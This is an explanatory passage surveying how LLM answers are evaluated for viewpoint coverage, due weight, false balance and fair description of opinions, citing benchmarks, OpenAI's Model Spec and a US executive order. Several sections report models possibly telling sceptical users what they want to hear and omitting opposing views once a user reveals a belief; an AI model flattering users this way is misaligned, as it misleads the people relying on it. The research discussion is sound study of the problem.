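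Votes are a rough measure of support. Each opinion gets all the votes of the comment it came from, and a group's popularity is the sum of its opinions' votes. In the parking thread, the public-street viewpoint gets 120 + 45 = 165 votes. The remark about the driveway gets 120, four times as many as the polite request, although readers may have been voting only for the sentence before it in the same comment.

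### Book reviews at two levels

Book reviews contain many opinions, few of them political. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) used Goodreads reviews from 2017 or earlier, which predate modern chatbots. They chose 100 books from five genres and collected 1,500 human reviews for each book. They used 1,000 of these as the book's reference set and held back the other 500 to measure how well people would score on the same test.

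The reference set has two levels, aspects and perspectives. A program first groups review sentences with similar meanings, and each group represents an "aspect" of the book that reviewers discuss. It then counts how many sentences each review devotes to each aspect, and sorts the reviews into five groups with similar combinations. Majer and colleagues treat these five groups as perspectives. For example, one reader might care about plot and pace, and another about the characters and the ending.

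Each model wrote 100 separate reviews of each book. Telling the model to write as a different person each time usually produced the widest range of aspects, and the table gives the scores for that method.

| Reviewer | Aspects covered | Perspectives covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 97.9% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 38.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 75.6% | 39.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 69.1% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65.5% | 50.4% |
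| People (held-back reviews) | – | 97.6% |

The models rank in exactly opposite orders in the two columns. Gemini mentioned nearly everything that human reviewers mention, but its reviews typically fell into only one or two of the five perspectives. A developer who wanted the most pluralistic of these models would choose Gemini for coverage of what human reviewers mention, but GPT-4.1 mini for range of perspectives. When the models were simply asked to write a review, the two rankings were almost unrelated.

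Both columns measure viewpoints only approximately. To check the aspects, which are groups of sentences, Majer and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 five sentences and asked it to find the one that came from a different group. It succeeded in 72 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on how similar the groups were, so the groups are coherent. But some of them are topics rather than viewpoints. One contained both praise for a book as something everyone should read and a complaint that it didn't deserve its place on lists of such books. A model that only praised the book could therefore cover this aspect and leave out the complaint.

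The perspective scores may instead understate how much the models' opinions varied. The program counted sentences, so it could have separated long reviews from short ones. Models tend to write reviews of similar length, which would put their reviews in few groups even if the opinions differed. The test also pools a hundred separate reviews, so it doesn't show how many perspectives a model would include in one answer.

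### Can models tell opinions apart?

All these methods rely on programs to decide when two texts express the same opinion. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models do this. They took 762 opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, a debating website whose users arrange short arguments for and against a claim. They then had GPT-4o write five versions of each opinion, each about 100 words long, borrowing details and style from related Reddit comments. Because they knew which opinion each version came from, they could check the models' answers without further labelling.

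In one task, a model read several of these passages joined together and counted the distinct opinions. In another, it matched a passage to its source among all the opinions on the topic. The table shows results for some of the 12 models and for people.

| | Exact count | Average error in the count | Correct opinion | Correct side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 44.0% | 1.01 | 90.6% | 94.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 0.97 | 72.0% | 80.2% |
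| GPT-4o-mini | 34.0% | 0.94 | 71.6% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.6% | 1.26 | 83.6% | 92.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 31.2% | 1.48 | 85.4% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 1.38 | 74.8% | 81.2% |

Models tended to count too many opinions. On the 47 texts that every model got wrong, 71.5 per cent of the answers were too high and 24.6 per cent too low. One of these texts had eight passages that expressed only four opinions, and four of the passages restated the idea that schools harm pupils' mental health by enforcing conformity. A program that overcounts this way would add duplicates to a reference set. The 47 texts are the hardest, though, and models may overcount less often on the rest.

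Some of the errors may also be in the answer key. One passage came from the opinion that online video games have extra features that make them more enjoyable than board games. The rewritten version mentioned rich stories and convenience, and Kialo lists the stories and not having to leave one's room as separate opinions. A model that counted these separately would have read the passage correctly but been marked wrong. People matched the key exactly only 44 per cent of the time, and their average error was no smaller than that of the best models. Readers seem to differ in how they divide a passage into opinions.

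When matching passages to opinions, models mostly confused opinions on the same side. For example, one passage defended trophy hunting on the grounds that it pays for conservation and brings money to local communities, and models confused the opinion about conservation with the one about communities. PluralEval's judge made the same kind of mistake when it accepted opinions that were merely on the same topic. The models in this test date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may distinguish opinions better, but some passages will still express more than one opinion.

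In a third task, models had to identify which side a mixed text supported overall. Every model failed on 34 of the texts, and 20 of those contained passages that conceded a point to one side before arguing for the other. For example, a writer might admit that legal cannabis carries health risks and then argue for legalisation. A model that misreads such passages could easily make the same mistake when judging a multi-perspective answer, which often contains many concessions.

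### Lists of values

Another kind of reference set is a fixed list of values for each situation. Researchers used such lists to evaluate Modular Pluralism, a system that combines a main model with smaller ones representing particular communities, and in VITAL, a benchmark of health questions. A program checks for textual entailment between the answer and each value, which means roughly that anyone who accepts the answer would have to accept the value. If a patient refuses a blood transfusion, the list might contain respect for her choice, protection of life and religious freedom. An answer that tells doctors to honour her decision entails respect for her choice, so it covers that value. The score is the share of the list that the answer covers.

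This avoids the work of splitting and merging comments, and every model is measured against the same list. But a value is only part of a viewpoint. Someone might appeal to compassion to argue for honouring the patient's refusal or for overriding it, and an answer that gave just one of these arguments would cover "compassion" in full. The programs also have trouble with long answers, as the OvertonBench researchers found.

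### What each reference set can detect

Wu and Bodhwani point out that a benchmark can measure coverage only of the viewpoints its collection method captures. Reference sets built from online texts often include viewpoints without anyone having judged whether they are reasonable, so a model may lose recall for leaving out a view that deserved to be left out.

| Reference set | An omission it can reveal | An omission it would miss |
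|---|---|---|
| Reddit threads | A reason that commenters gave | A view whose holders don't write on Reddit |
| Book reviews | A topic, or a mix of topics, that readers raise | The opposite opinion on a topic already covered |
| Kialo debates | A particular argument for or against a claim | A view that rejects the claim's terms altogether |
| Lists of values | A value that the answer never appeals to | A second position that rests on the same value |

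The score also depends on how finely the set divides what people wrote. The next table shows four ways of scoring the model's answer to the parking question, using the same comments.

| Division of the comments | Items in the set | Items covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| For or against asking him to stop | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| For, against or undecided | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Viewpoints, after merging | 5 | 2 | 0.40 |
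| Single opinions, before merging | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |

A finer division usually lowers the score because the answer has to cover more viewpoints. The last row is an exception because, without merging, the public-street opinion is counted twice and the model gets credit both times. Poor merging therefore favours models that repeat popular opinions, and it can hide the omission of rare ones.

Some researchers compare texts directly so that they don't have to choose categories. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, turned each text into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. A text in the human reference set counted as covered if any of the model's texts lay within a fixed distance of it. They tested five open models on creative tasks, such as thinking of uses for everyday objects, and compared each model with an equally large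 group of people who were not in the reference set. At the middle of three distances, the people covered 89 per cent of the reference texts in the everyday objects task, and the models averaged 35 per cent.

Like the choice of categories, the choice of distance affects the size of the measured gap. On that task, the models' coverage was 21 per cent of the human figure at the shortest distance, 40 per cent at the middle one and 60 per cent at the longest. The models still fell short of the human group on all three tasks at all three distances Yang and colleagues used. Closeness is also an imperfect sign of agreement, since, as Yao notes, two texts can express the same opinion but lie far apart because of their framing or supporting details.

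## How much weight each view gets, and false balance

Coverage measures only whether a viewpoint is present, so a reply can include every viewpoint in the reference set and still mislead. For example, a reply about childhood vaccines might spend four paragraphs on parents who believe that vaccines cause autism and one sentence on the research that found no link. A reader would get the wrong idea of how the two views compare. A view's weight includes the space it gets and everything else in the reply that indicates how seriously to take it.

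### Three ways to divide the space

Suppose a town is thinking of closing Mill Street to cars, and someone asks a model whether the shops there would lose trade. In a poll, 60 per cent of residents expect the shops to lose trade, 30 per cent expect little change and 10 per cent expect a gain. Researchers who studied 20 similar streets that closed to cars found that trade fell on 3, hardly changed on 12 and rose on 5. (These numbers are invented.) The model has 300 words to divide between the three views.

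A language model could weight K views equally, giving each a share of 1/K. It could weight them by how many people hold them, giving view i the share n_i/N, where n_i of the N residents hold it. Or it could weight them by the evidence, giving view i the share e_i/E, where the results on e_i of the E streets matched view i.

| View | Equal space | By number of people | By evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
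| The shops would lose trade | 100 words | 180 words | 45 words |
| Little would change | 100 words | 90 words | 180 words |
| The shops would gain trade | 100 words | 30 words | 75 words |

The most popular view gets four times as much space under the second rule as under the third. Equal space here differs from each of those two divisions by 80 words, so it is equally wrong whichever of them is right, and is a less safe compromise than it looks.

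When each view gets equal space, a group's share also depends on how the reply divides the views. If the reply splits the pessimists into those who worry about customers with cars and those who worry about deliveries, three views become four, and the pessimists' share rises from a third to a half. Their share under the second rule stays the same because the number of pessimists hasn't changed.

Some methods described earlier already favour the second rule. When statements differ in length, Fish and colleagues' method requires a longer statement to represent more people. The weighted OvertonScore also counts people, but not the number of words each view receives.

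The evidence rule is harder to apply than it looks in the Mill Street example, because studies differ in quality and one good study can outweigh ten poor ones. Following the rule strictly also gives odd results. The evidence that human activity is warming the climate is so strong that the opposing view would get only a handful of words, too few to explain what is wrong with it. A reply can discuss a popular mistake in 100 words without endorsing it, if those words explain why it is wrong.

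### Facts, values and mixed questions

The evidence rule is right for Mill Street because the user asked what will happen to the shops, and the residents' guesses are poor evidence about that. If the user had asked what residents expect, the poll would be the evidence, and each view should get space according to how many residents hold it.

No study can show whether a quiet street is worth a longer walk from the car. On a pure question of value like this, a model can give each view equal space or space in proportion to how many people hold it, and the right choice depends on why the user is asking. A councillor who wants to predict the reaction to a plan needs to know which view is most common. Someone still making up their mind gains little from a longer version of the majority's case, and would be better served by comparable space for each serious position. The reply can still include one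 sentence on how many people hold each view.

Many political questions combine facts and values. For example, "Should our country tax carbon emissions?" contains at least three questions that need different treatment.

| Part of the question | Kind | A reasonable way to weight it |
|---|---|---|
| Are human emissions warming the climate? | Settled fact | State the answer once, without an opposing case |
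| How far would the tax cut emissions, and who would pay most? | Uncertain fact | Give the range of estimates, with more space for the better-supported ones |
| How much should people give up now for those born later? | Value | Give comparable space to each serious position |

One person may oppose a carbon tax because they think global warming is natural, and another because they think the tax would hit poor households hardest. The evidence is strongly against the first reason, but the second may well be correct, depending on how the government spends the revenue. A reply that presents only the first reason as "the other side" creates false balance about the science and omits a better argument against the tax.

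The opposite mistake is to treat the scientific consensus as enough to decide the policy. A reply might go straight from "scientists agree that emissions cause warming" to "so the tax is necessary", as if everyone who opposed the tax rejected the science. A reply can avoid both mistakes by tying each policy to a value. For example, it could say that the case for the tax is strong if you care most about future generations, but depends largely on who gets the money back if your main concern is fuel bills this winter.

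### Order, hedging and the last word

A reply can give two views the same number of words and still favour one by putting it first, ending with it, or stating its claims firmly while hedging the other side's. Daffara and colleagues list some of the wording that researchers use to detect a leaning, including hedges such as "possibly" and factive verbs such as "reveal", which take for granted that a claim is true. "The report revealed that trade fell" commits the writer to the claim that trade fell, while "the report said that trade fell" does not.

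These signals can conflict, as they do in a sample answer about whether taxes on the wealthy should rise. OpenAI wrote it as an example of balance, and it appears in the *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave.

| | Case for higher taxes | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 54 | 64 |
| Position | First | Second, just before a neutral closing sentence |
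| Typical wording | Taxes "can generate" revenue | Taxes "may" have unintended consequences and "could" discourage investment |

The case against the tax gets 54 per cent of the words given to the two sides and comes closer to the end, but its claims are more heavily hedged. The answer would seem to lean slightly against the tax if we counted only words, and towards it if we counted only hedges. Most readers would probably call it balanced. A fair test of weight therefore needs to report several measures separately, because opposite tilts could cancel out in a single score.

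Asking a model the same question repeatedly is an easy way to test whether it tends to put one side first. If two sides were equally likely to come first, one or the other would do so in at least 61 of 100 replies only about 3.5 per cent of the time. A consistent order isn't always a fault, since it makes sense to begin with the better-supported answer to a factual question.

### False balance in the press

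Reporters have long tried to be fair by quoting both sides of a dispute. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined this habit in 636 climate articles published in four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to global warming and the view that natural changes alone explain it. Scientists were far less divided, so this balance gave readers a biased picture.

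Derek Koehler tested the effect on readers in experiments published in 2016. Participants saw how many experts took each side on several issues, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. These participants saw less difference between issues on which experts mostly agreed and issues on which they were split, even though they had the actual numbers. If a model's reply gives two sides paragraphs of equal length, a sentence about the scientific consensus may therefore not be enough to undo the impression they leave.

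Wikipedia's "due weight" rule requires articles to represent significant views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. The general public's opinion doesn't count, so an article about the Earth doesn't need to give space to people who think it is flat. The rule lets editors rely on specialists' judgment of the evidence instead of their own.

Due weight works less well for values. If most published writing about car-free streets comes from urban planners, an answer that follows the sources will give planners' priorities more space than those of people who drive to work. The planners may know more about traffic, but that doesn't make them better judges of how much a quiet street is worth. A model trained on published text could favor the same priorities without anyone intending it.

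### How models respond to a sceptical user

There is some reason to expect models to present false balance when a user doubts an established finding. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* reports that OpenAI acknowledges that the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer those that match their own political views. A model could learn from such ratings to tell a doubter that the science is unsettled.

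Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, using three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B). Some prompts asked about an established fact, and others presented a common myth as the user's own belief. Cheon kept the question the same and varied the user's stated attitude, which was neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. Cheon included the concerned version to check whether models react to any sign of involvement or only to doubt.

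The study measured the answers in three ways:

1. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for false balance and for faithfulness to the consensus.
2. A program measured how often the answer used language that asserted the consensus, hedged, or presented the sides as balanced.
3. A judge saw pairs of answers to the same item and chose the one that asserted the consensus more strongly.

The judge's scores for false balance stayed close to 0 at every level of scepticism. On climate change, the models differed in how often they used assertive language.

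| Model | Change in assertive language, neutral to strongly sceptical user | Cheon's name for the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | +0.119 | Reactive assertion |
| Qwen | +0.054 | Surface hedging |
| Mistral | +0.002 | Non-response |

Llama's answers asserted the consensus more strongly when the user doubted it, with the rate nearly tripling from 0.066 to 0.185. Qwen also became somewhat more assertive, but in a softer tone. Mistral hardly changed. The concerned user had almost no effect on any of them. In the paired comparison, the judge picked Llama's answer to the strongly sceptical user as more assertive 63.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

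Cheon also combined the language counts into a single score,

B = hedging + false balance − assertion,

where a higher B means a weaker commitment to the consensus. B can fall just because a model repeats the consensus more often, even if it gives the other side as much space as before. Cheon therefore checked the parts separately. In Llama's answers about climate change, assertion rose by 0.042 for each step up in scepticism, while hedging and false balance barely moved.

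The result is weaker for vaccines. When the user became strongly sceptical, Llama's assertive language in reply to myths rose by 0.133 on climate change but fell by 0.050 on vaccines. Its overall B score fell by 0.046 per step on climate change, but the published statistical model implies a rise of about 0.005 per step on vaccines. That rise is too small to call a shift towards false balance, but Llama's pushback on vaccines no longer increased with the user's scepticism. Qwen's answers changed about as much on vaccine facts as on climate facts, so not all models have this problem.

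Cheon also tested five-turn conversations in which the messages grew more sceptical about climate change. Llama's statements of established facts became weaker, by 0.38 points on average, while its corrections of myths became firmer, by 0.50 points. Because these changes partly offset each other, the average over all items fell by only 0.09. Mistral, whose answers had not changed after a single sceptical message, became more assertive. This part of the study used few items, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

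To explain the three patterns, Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The classifiers were always right for Llama and Qwen, but at best 72 per cent right for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral seemed steady mainly because its internal activity hardly reflected the user's doubt. This is plausible, but the published margins of error imply only about 50 test cases per model. Cheon also inserted internal activity from a neutral prompt into Llama's processing of a sceptical one, but the effect was not statistically significant.

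The measures may also miss some kinds of false balance. A count of phrases can't detect an answer that gives a myth half its space without using any of the expected wording. The judge could have detected this, but its scale was too coarse to register even Llama's large change in assertion, so it might also have missed modest changes in balance. Cheon left questions of value out of the main results, so the study doesn't cover mixed questions such as whether to tax carbon. The reported total of 135,000 responses is hard to reconstruct, because the paper's breakdown into three models, three topics and 22,500 conditions would make 202,500.

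The findings are good evidence that not every model gives in to a doubter. They are weaker evidence about the much larger models that most people use in 2026, which were trained differently.

### Treating an open question as settled

A model can also err in the other direction and give one answer where informed people or institutions disagree. Malaysia's year of independence, for example, can be 1957 or 1963. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu collected 1,139 disputed factual claims from Wikidata, a public database that supplies Wikipedia with facts, and tested whether four models acknowledged the disputes. None did so reliably, and the models' reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem before answering, did more harm than good.

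Fane and Surdeanu argue that some factual questions have several legitimate answers, depending on whose sources and authority one accepts. More reasoning may not help if the model uses it to look for the single best answer. The model might weigh the case for 1957 against the case for 1963, decide on 1957, and leave 1963 out of the reply. This is only a guess at the cause, but a developer could test it by checking whether the dispute appears in the model's reasoning when it is missing from the answer.

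Deciding which disputes count is the difficult part of building such a benchmark. *DYNAMICQA* (2024), an earlier dataset, takes its disputed facts from the edit histories of controversial Wikipedia articles. Suppose an article says that a dish comes from Greece, one editor changes this to Turkey, and another changes it back. Because the second change restores the original text exactly, the pair counts as a reverted edit. If the two versions differ by only one word, the dataset records "Greece" and "Turkey" as competing answers. It excludes pairs in which an editor was anonymous, to remove vandalism, and changes that only reword the text.

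This is a clever way to find disagreements, but a stubborn editor with a registered account can prolong one about a fact that the evidence settles. The method may also miss a serious dispute if expressing it takes more than a one-word change. Wikidata has a related problem, because someone can dispute a claim without having good reasons. A model that mentioned every recorded dispute would do well on a test of whether it acknowledges disagreement, but it would also produce a lot of false balance.

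Developers therefore need to test for both errors together. Suppose a developer asks a model 100 questions with settled answers and 100 open ones, and scores whether it correctly treats each as settled or disputed. A model that calls everything disputed gets all the open questions right and all the settled ones wrong. A model that always gives one confident answer gets the opposite result. A developer who ran only the half on which the model does well would miss its error.

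*Preserving Historical Truth* describes a dataset of 500 contested historical events from 45 countries. Each event has a factual account and a "revisionist" one, which distorts, omits or reframes established facts. The researchers asked several medium-sized models about each event in 11 different ways. The share of revisionist answers varied with the model, the country and the type of prompt, so a user's wording can affect how much weight a model gives to the established account.

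When someone denies a well-documented massacre, a model can present one account as true and the other as false. This works less well when historians disagree about the causes of a war, because a fair answer might have to include parts of both accounts. The same conversation can also include both a denial that a massacre happened and an argument about the number of victims. A model should plainly reject the denial and, where records are incomplete, give a range for the number.

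### OpenAI's rules on weight

Developers have written their own rules for these choices. Under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, a model answering a factual question should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question such as euthanasia, it should generally give the context without taking a stance, but it should say clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong. It should also avoid "false neutrality" when there is no valid opposing view.

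For topics with several perspectives, OpenAI told the model to divide attention in proportion to each position's "level of acceptance and evidential support". These are the second and third rules from the Mill Street example, and the sentence leaves out how to combine them. Averaging the two shares would give the three views about 112, 135 and 53 words. Multiplying the shares and scaling the results to total 300 words would give about 92, 183 and 25. Under the instruction for factual questions, evidence would count for more on Mill Street, but that instruction doesn't help much with a carbon tax, where a single view can be popular, rest on a value and rely on a doubtful forecast.

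The document also calls for the strongest arguments for each position. This protects well against caricature, but it tends to give each view equal space, because a strong argument for a rare view needs about as many words as one for a common view. The sample answer on taxes gives the two sides nearly equal space and doesn't include how many people agree with each or how good the evidence is. The answer is sensible, but a reader couldn't work out its proportions from the rule.

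OpenAI has since revised the document, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version, dated October 29, 2026. It is organised around five values, including honesty and human agency. It keeps objectivity as a strong default, according to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not guess that they want one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the previous one and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

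His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The October 2025 version had the same weakness on false neutrality. One of its examples asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, which almost anyone would correctly answer with a plain yes. An example about a popular belief with weak but real evidence would have been more useful.

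The rule about not guessing what users want affects how much weight each view gets. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override objectivity, so that the model's account of the facts doesn't drift without the user noticing. A user who mentions opposing car-free streets should therefore get the same balance of views as anyone else. In PluralEval, which predates the new version, models left out more opposing views once a user had revealed a belief, which suggests that they often fall short of this standard.

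OpenAI also promised never to use system messages, its own hidden instructions, to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. The promise is one of its "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged in the new version. It doesn't prevent bias that comes from the training text or from raters' preferences, which can arise without anyone intending it.

Models may also fall short of a written rule. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own guidelines, with each developer's models as judges, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20 per cent. In March 2026, OpenAI released its own test suite, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented as a way to measure how well models follow its Model Spec. OpenAI reports broad improvement over time, but acknowledges that a small part of this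 comes from judging older models by newer rules. The suite uses a small number of examples to cover as many rules as possible. That may be enough to catch a model that ignores a rule, but detecting a consistent bias in how much space each view gets, or in which order they appear, takes many replies to the same question.

### The US order on "unbiased" models

President Trump's order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two principles for the models that US federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", is that a model should give truthful answers to factual questions, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", is that it should be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of ideological dogmas. The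 order names diversity, equity and inclusion as such a dogma.

The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 telling agencies to write the principles into their contracts for language models and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. Sellers have to supply documents about the model and a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

The first principle fits the evidence rule, and it covers both false balance about settled facts and false certainty about disputed ones. Fane and Surdeanu's results suggest that false certainty would be hard for models to avoid. On questions of value, the order requires neutrality but doesn't specify whether that means equal space, space in proportion to each view's number of supporters, or no answer at all. Naming one side's ideas as a dogma also makes the standard harder to apply evenly. A model that sets out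 the case for affirmative action at length might be giving a significant view its due weight or favouring a dogma, and the order provides no way to tell which.

The order and OpenAI's rules differ most clearly over what a developer may hide. The order lets developers build in a partisan judgment only if the user asks for it or can readily find out about it. In an example from the October 2025 Model Spec, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user asks whether it believes in the policy. OpenAI wants the model to argue against the policy, and notes that the user may not know about the instruction. A company that sold that product to a federal agency would have to make the instruction easy for users to find.

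## Whether a view is stated as its holders would state it

A reply can give a view a fair share of space and still describe something hardly any of its holders believe. Suppose a small minority of parents in a country teach their children at home and think they shouldn't need the state's permission. One of them might say, "I know how my daughter learns, and she's doing better here than she did at school. Check that she can read, by all means, but don't make me ask first." A model that lists the main views on home education could misstate this position in four ways.

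| Fault | Sentence in the reply | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| The weakest argument stands for the whole | "Supporters like the fact that children can sleep later." | Some do, but that isn't why they want the law to leave them alone |
| The position is exaggerated | "Supporters think the state should have no role in education." | This mother would accept a reading test |
| Internal disagreement disappears | "Supporters want to raise their children in their own faith." | Others left school because of bullying or a disability |
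| The view is in its opponents' vocabulary | "Supporters want to keep children out of school without oversight." | She would say that she is teaching her daughter |

Each sentence is true of some home educators, so a fact check might not catch the problem. A judge that checks only whether the position appears would probably count it as covered.

Sometimes the opponents' vocabulary comes from the user. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that a contested term in the prompt can shift a model's own stance. They didn't measure how the models described other people's views, but a model may well repeat the user's phrase when asked why some parents "keep their children out of school". Supporters' vocabulary can be loaded too. "Educational freedom" suggests that anyone who disagrees opposes freedom. A reply can use each side's own terms to explain that side, and plainer ones everywhere else.

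### The ideological Turing test

The holders of a view are in the best position to notice these faults. In a blog post for Econlib (2011), the libertarian economist Bryan Caplan proposed using their judgment in an "ideological Turing test", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. He wanted to settle a claim by another economist, Paul Krugman, that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the reverse. Caplan would join a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. If the voters could only guess, the impostor would get about one vote in six.

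Caplan also described the goal as stating an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as its proponents do. This differs from passing as a proponent, because many people explain their own views badly, and an impostor who explained those views very well might be easier to spot.

In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) ran a version of the test with real adherents as judges. They recruited 600 people in the UK, 100 from each side of the disputes over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons, from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written them. Ten people from each side rated each reason.

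An imitation passed if a supporter of the view rated it at least as highly as supporters rated their own side's reasons on average, with that average rounded to a whole number.

| View | Supporters' rating of their own side's reasons | Supporters' rating of opponents' imitations | Imitations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| For veganism | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% |
| Against veganism | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% |
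| For Covid-19 vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% |
| Against Covid-19 vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% |
| For leaving the EU | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% |
| For remaining in the EU | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% |

People seem to understand their opponents' views fairly well, though least well on vaccines. Those who spent more time reading about a topic, or discussing it with people who disagreed, were no more likely to pass the test.

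The second row shows a weakness in using agreement as the measure, since people can agree with a reason without recognising it as their own. Non-vegans were lukewarm about every reason, so an imitation could pass with a score of 4, "neither agree nor disagree". When Brand and colleagues required at least "agree", only 32 per cent of vegans' imitations passed. Non-vegans even agreed slightly more with reasons for veganism (4.55) than with reasons against it. By the looser standard, the average argument for veganism would have passed as a statement of the non-vegan view.

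Before anyone rated the imitations, the researchers also put every reason in the first person and took out insults. One writer described opponents of the vaccine as "idiots" who expect to become magnetic, but the raters saw only a sentence that began "I think I will become magnetic". These edits hid which side the writer was on, but they also removed some of the hostile words that a test of fair description should detect.

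### Running the test on a model

Nobody seems to have published a version in which real adherents judge a model's account of their view. Anthropic has trained its Claude models with the aim of passing the ideological Turing test, as Harvey (2025) reports in *Anthropic*. A direct test could adapt the British design:

1. Supporters of a view write down their reasons for holding it.
2. The model writes reasons for the same view, and so do some of its opponents.
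3. The researchers make the texts similar in length and grammar but leave loaded words alone.
4. New supporters, who don't know the source of each text, say whether it gives a reason they would give, in words they would use.

The supporters' own texts show what score is realistic, and the opponents' texts show how well an ordinary outsider does. Without both, a 60 per cent pass rate for the model would be hard to interpret.

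Caplan's suggestion of asking the judges to spot the impostor would work less well with a model. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for choices and guessed whether a person or a language model had written them. They guessed correctly more often than chance would predict, but less than 75 per cent of the time. A home educator might therefore reject a fair account because it sounds machine-written.

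Style and content are hard to separate completely. Stanford University (2025) describes research in which readers found people's political appeals persuasive for their stories and personal experience, and models' appeals persuasive for their logic and facts. If a mother teaches at home mainly because of what happened to her daughter, a model that turns this into a general claim about "individualised instruction" has changed her reason as well as her style.

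Even when people approve a statement of their view, it may not convey the view as their own words would. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 people each wrote a paragraph about their opinion on a political proposition. A model wrote another paragraph from their answers, and they edited it until it reflected their opinion. More than 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing where they came from. These readers formed systematically different impressions from the two versions, although the same person had approved both.

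A model could pass the test every time with one safe reason, such as not wanting animals to suffer, and never mention that vegans disagree with each other. It could also pass with a false argument. Opponents of the Covid-19 vaccines rated their own side's reasons 5.57 on average, having been told that nobody had checked the facts. A good reply would state such a view as its holders do and then correct it. *On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests (CHITTs)*, a forum post, proposes a stricter version that forbids leaving out relevant information or making the other side look irrational, and adds long questioning by experts. That would be a better test of understanding, but few people could judge it and each trial would take hours.

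### Measuring caricature without asking the holders

Researchers have also looked for caricature by having a model adopt a persona, speaking as a member of some group. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) did this with GPT-4 in *CoMPosT*. They define a caricature as a portrayal that sets its subject apart from other people (individuation) by overstating the subject's distinctive features (exaggeration).

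In the test for individuation, GPT-4 wrote 100 comments on a topic as, for example, a nonbinary person, and 100 as simply "a person". A program converted each comment into numbers representing its meaning. A classifier trained on 80 per cent of the comments then guessed which set each remaining comment came from. The score is the share it got right, so 0.5 means that it couldn't tell the two sets apart. A high score isn't necessarily a fault, because groups can have different opinions.

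The exaggeration score is more complicated. The researchers first collected comments by the persona on no particular topic, and comments by "a person" on the topic. They found k words that are typical of the persona's comments and m words that are typical of the topic, and represented each word as a list of numbers too. They then subtracted one average from the other:

V = (1/k) Σ pᵢ − (1/m) Σ tⱼ,

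where pᵢ is a persona word and tⱼ a topic word. V is a direction that points away from the topic and towards the persona. Let c be the average cosine similarity between a set of comments and V, which measures how closely they point the same way. The score is

E = (c_persona,topic − c_person,topic) / (c_persona − c_person,topic),

where c_persona is for the comments with no topic. Suppose that the similarity is 0.10 for a person on the topic, 0.50 for the persona on no topic and 0.30 for the persona on the topic. Then E = 0.20/0.40 = 0.5. A score of 0 means that the persona discusses the topic like anyone else, and 1 means that it talks as if nobody had mentioned a topic. When the topic was computers and electronics, the comments by a "nonbinary person" were mainly about identity.

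The classifier could tell text written as each persona from text written as "a person" more often than chance. In comments for an online forum, the exaggeration scores were highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas. In answers to interview questions, the highest-scoring personas were the same, except that an 80-year-old replaced the Black persona. General topics such as health led to more exaggeration than specific questions did, perhaps because a vague topic gives the model little to write about except the persona.

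No members of these groups took part in the study. Cheng and colleagues compare the model only with itself, so an accurate imitation of people who often mention their identity would also score high. The measure can also miss stereotypes. The "woman" persona scored low, although one comment it wrote without a set topic was about being pleased with her new vacuum cleaner. *Shachi* (2025) repeats the measurements with GPT-3.5, an even older model.

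### Members, outsiders and models

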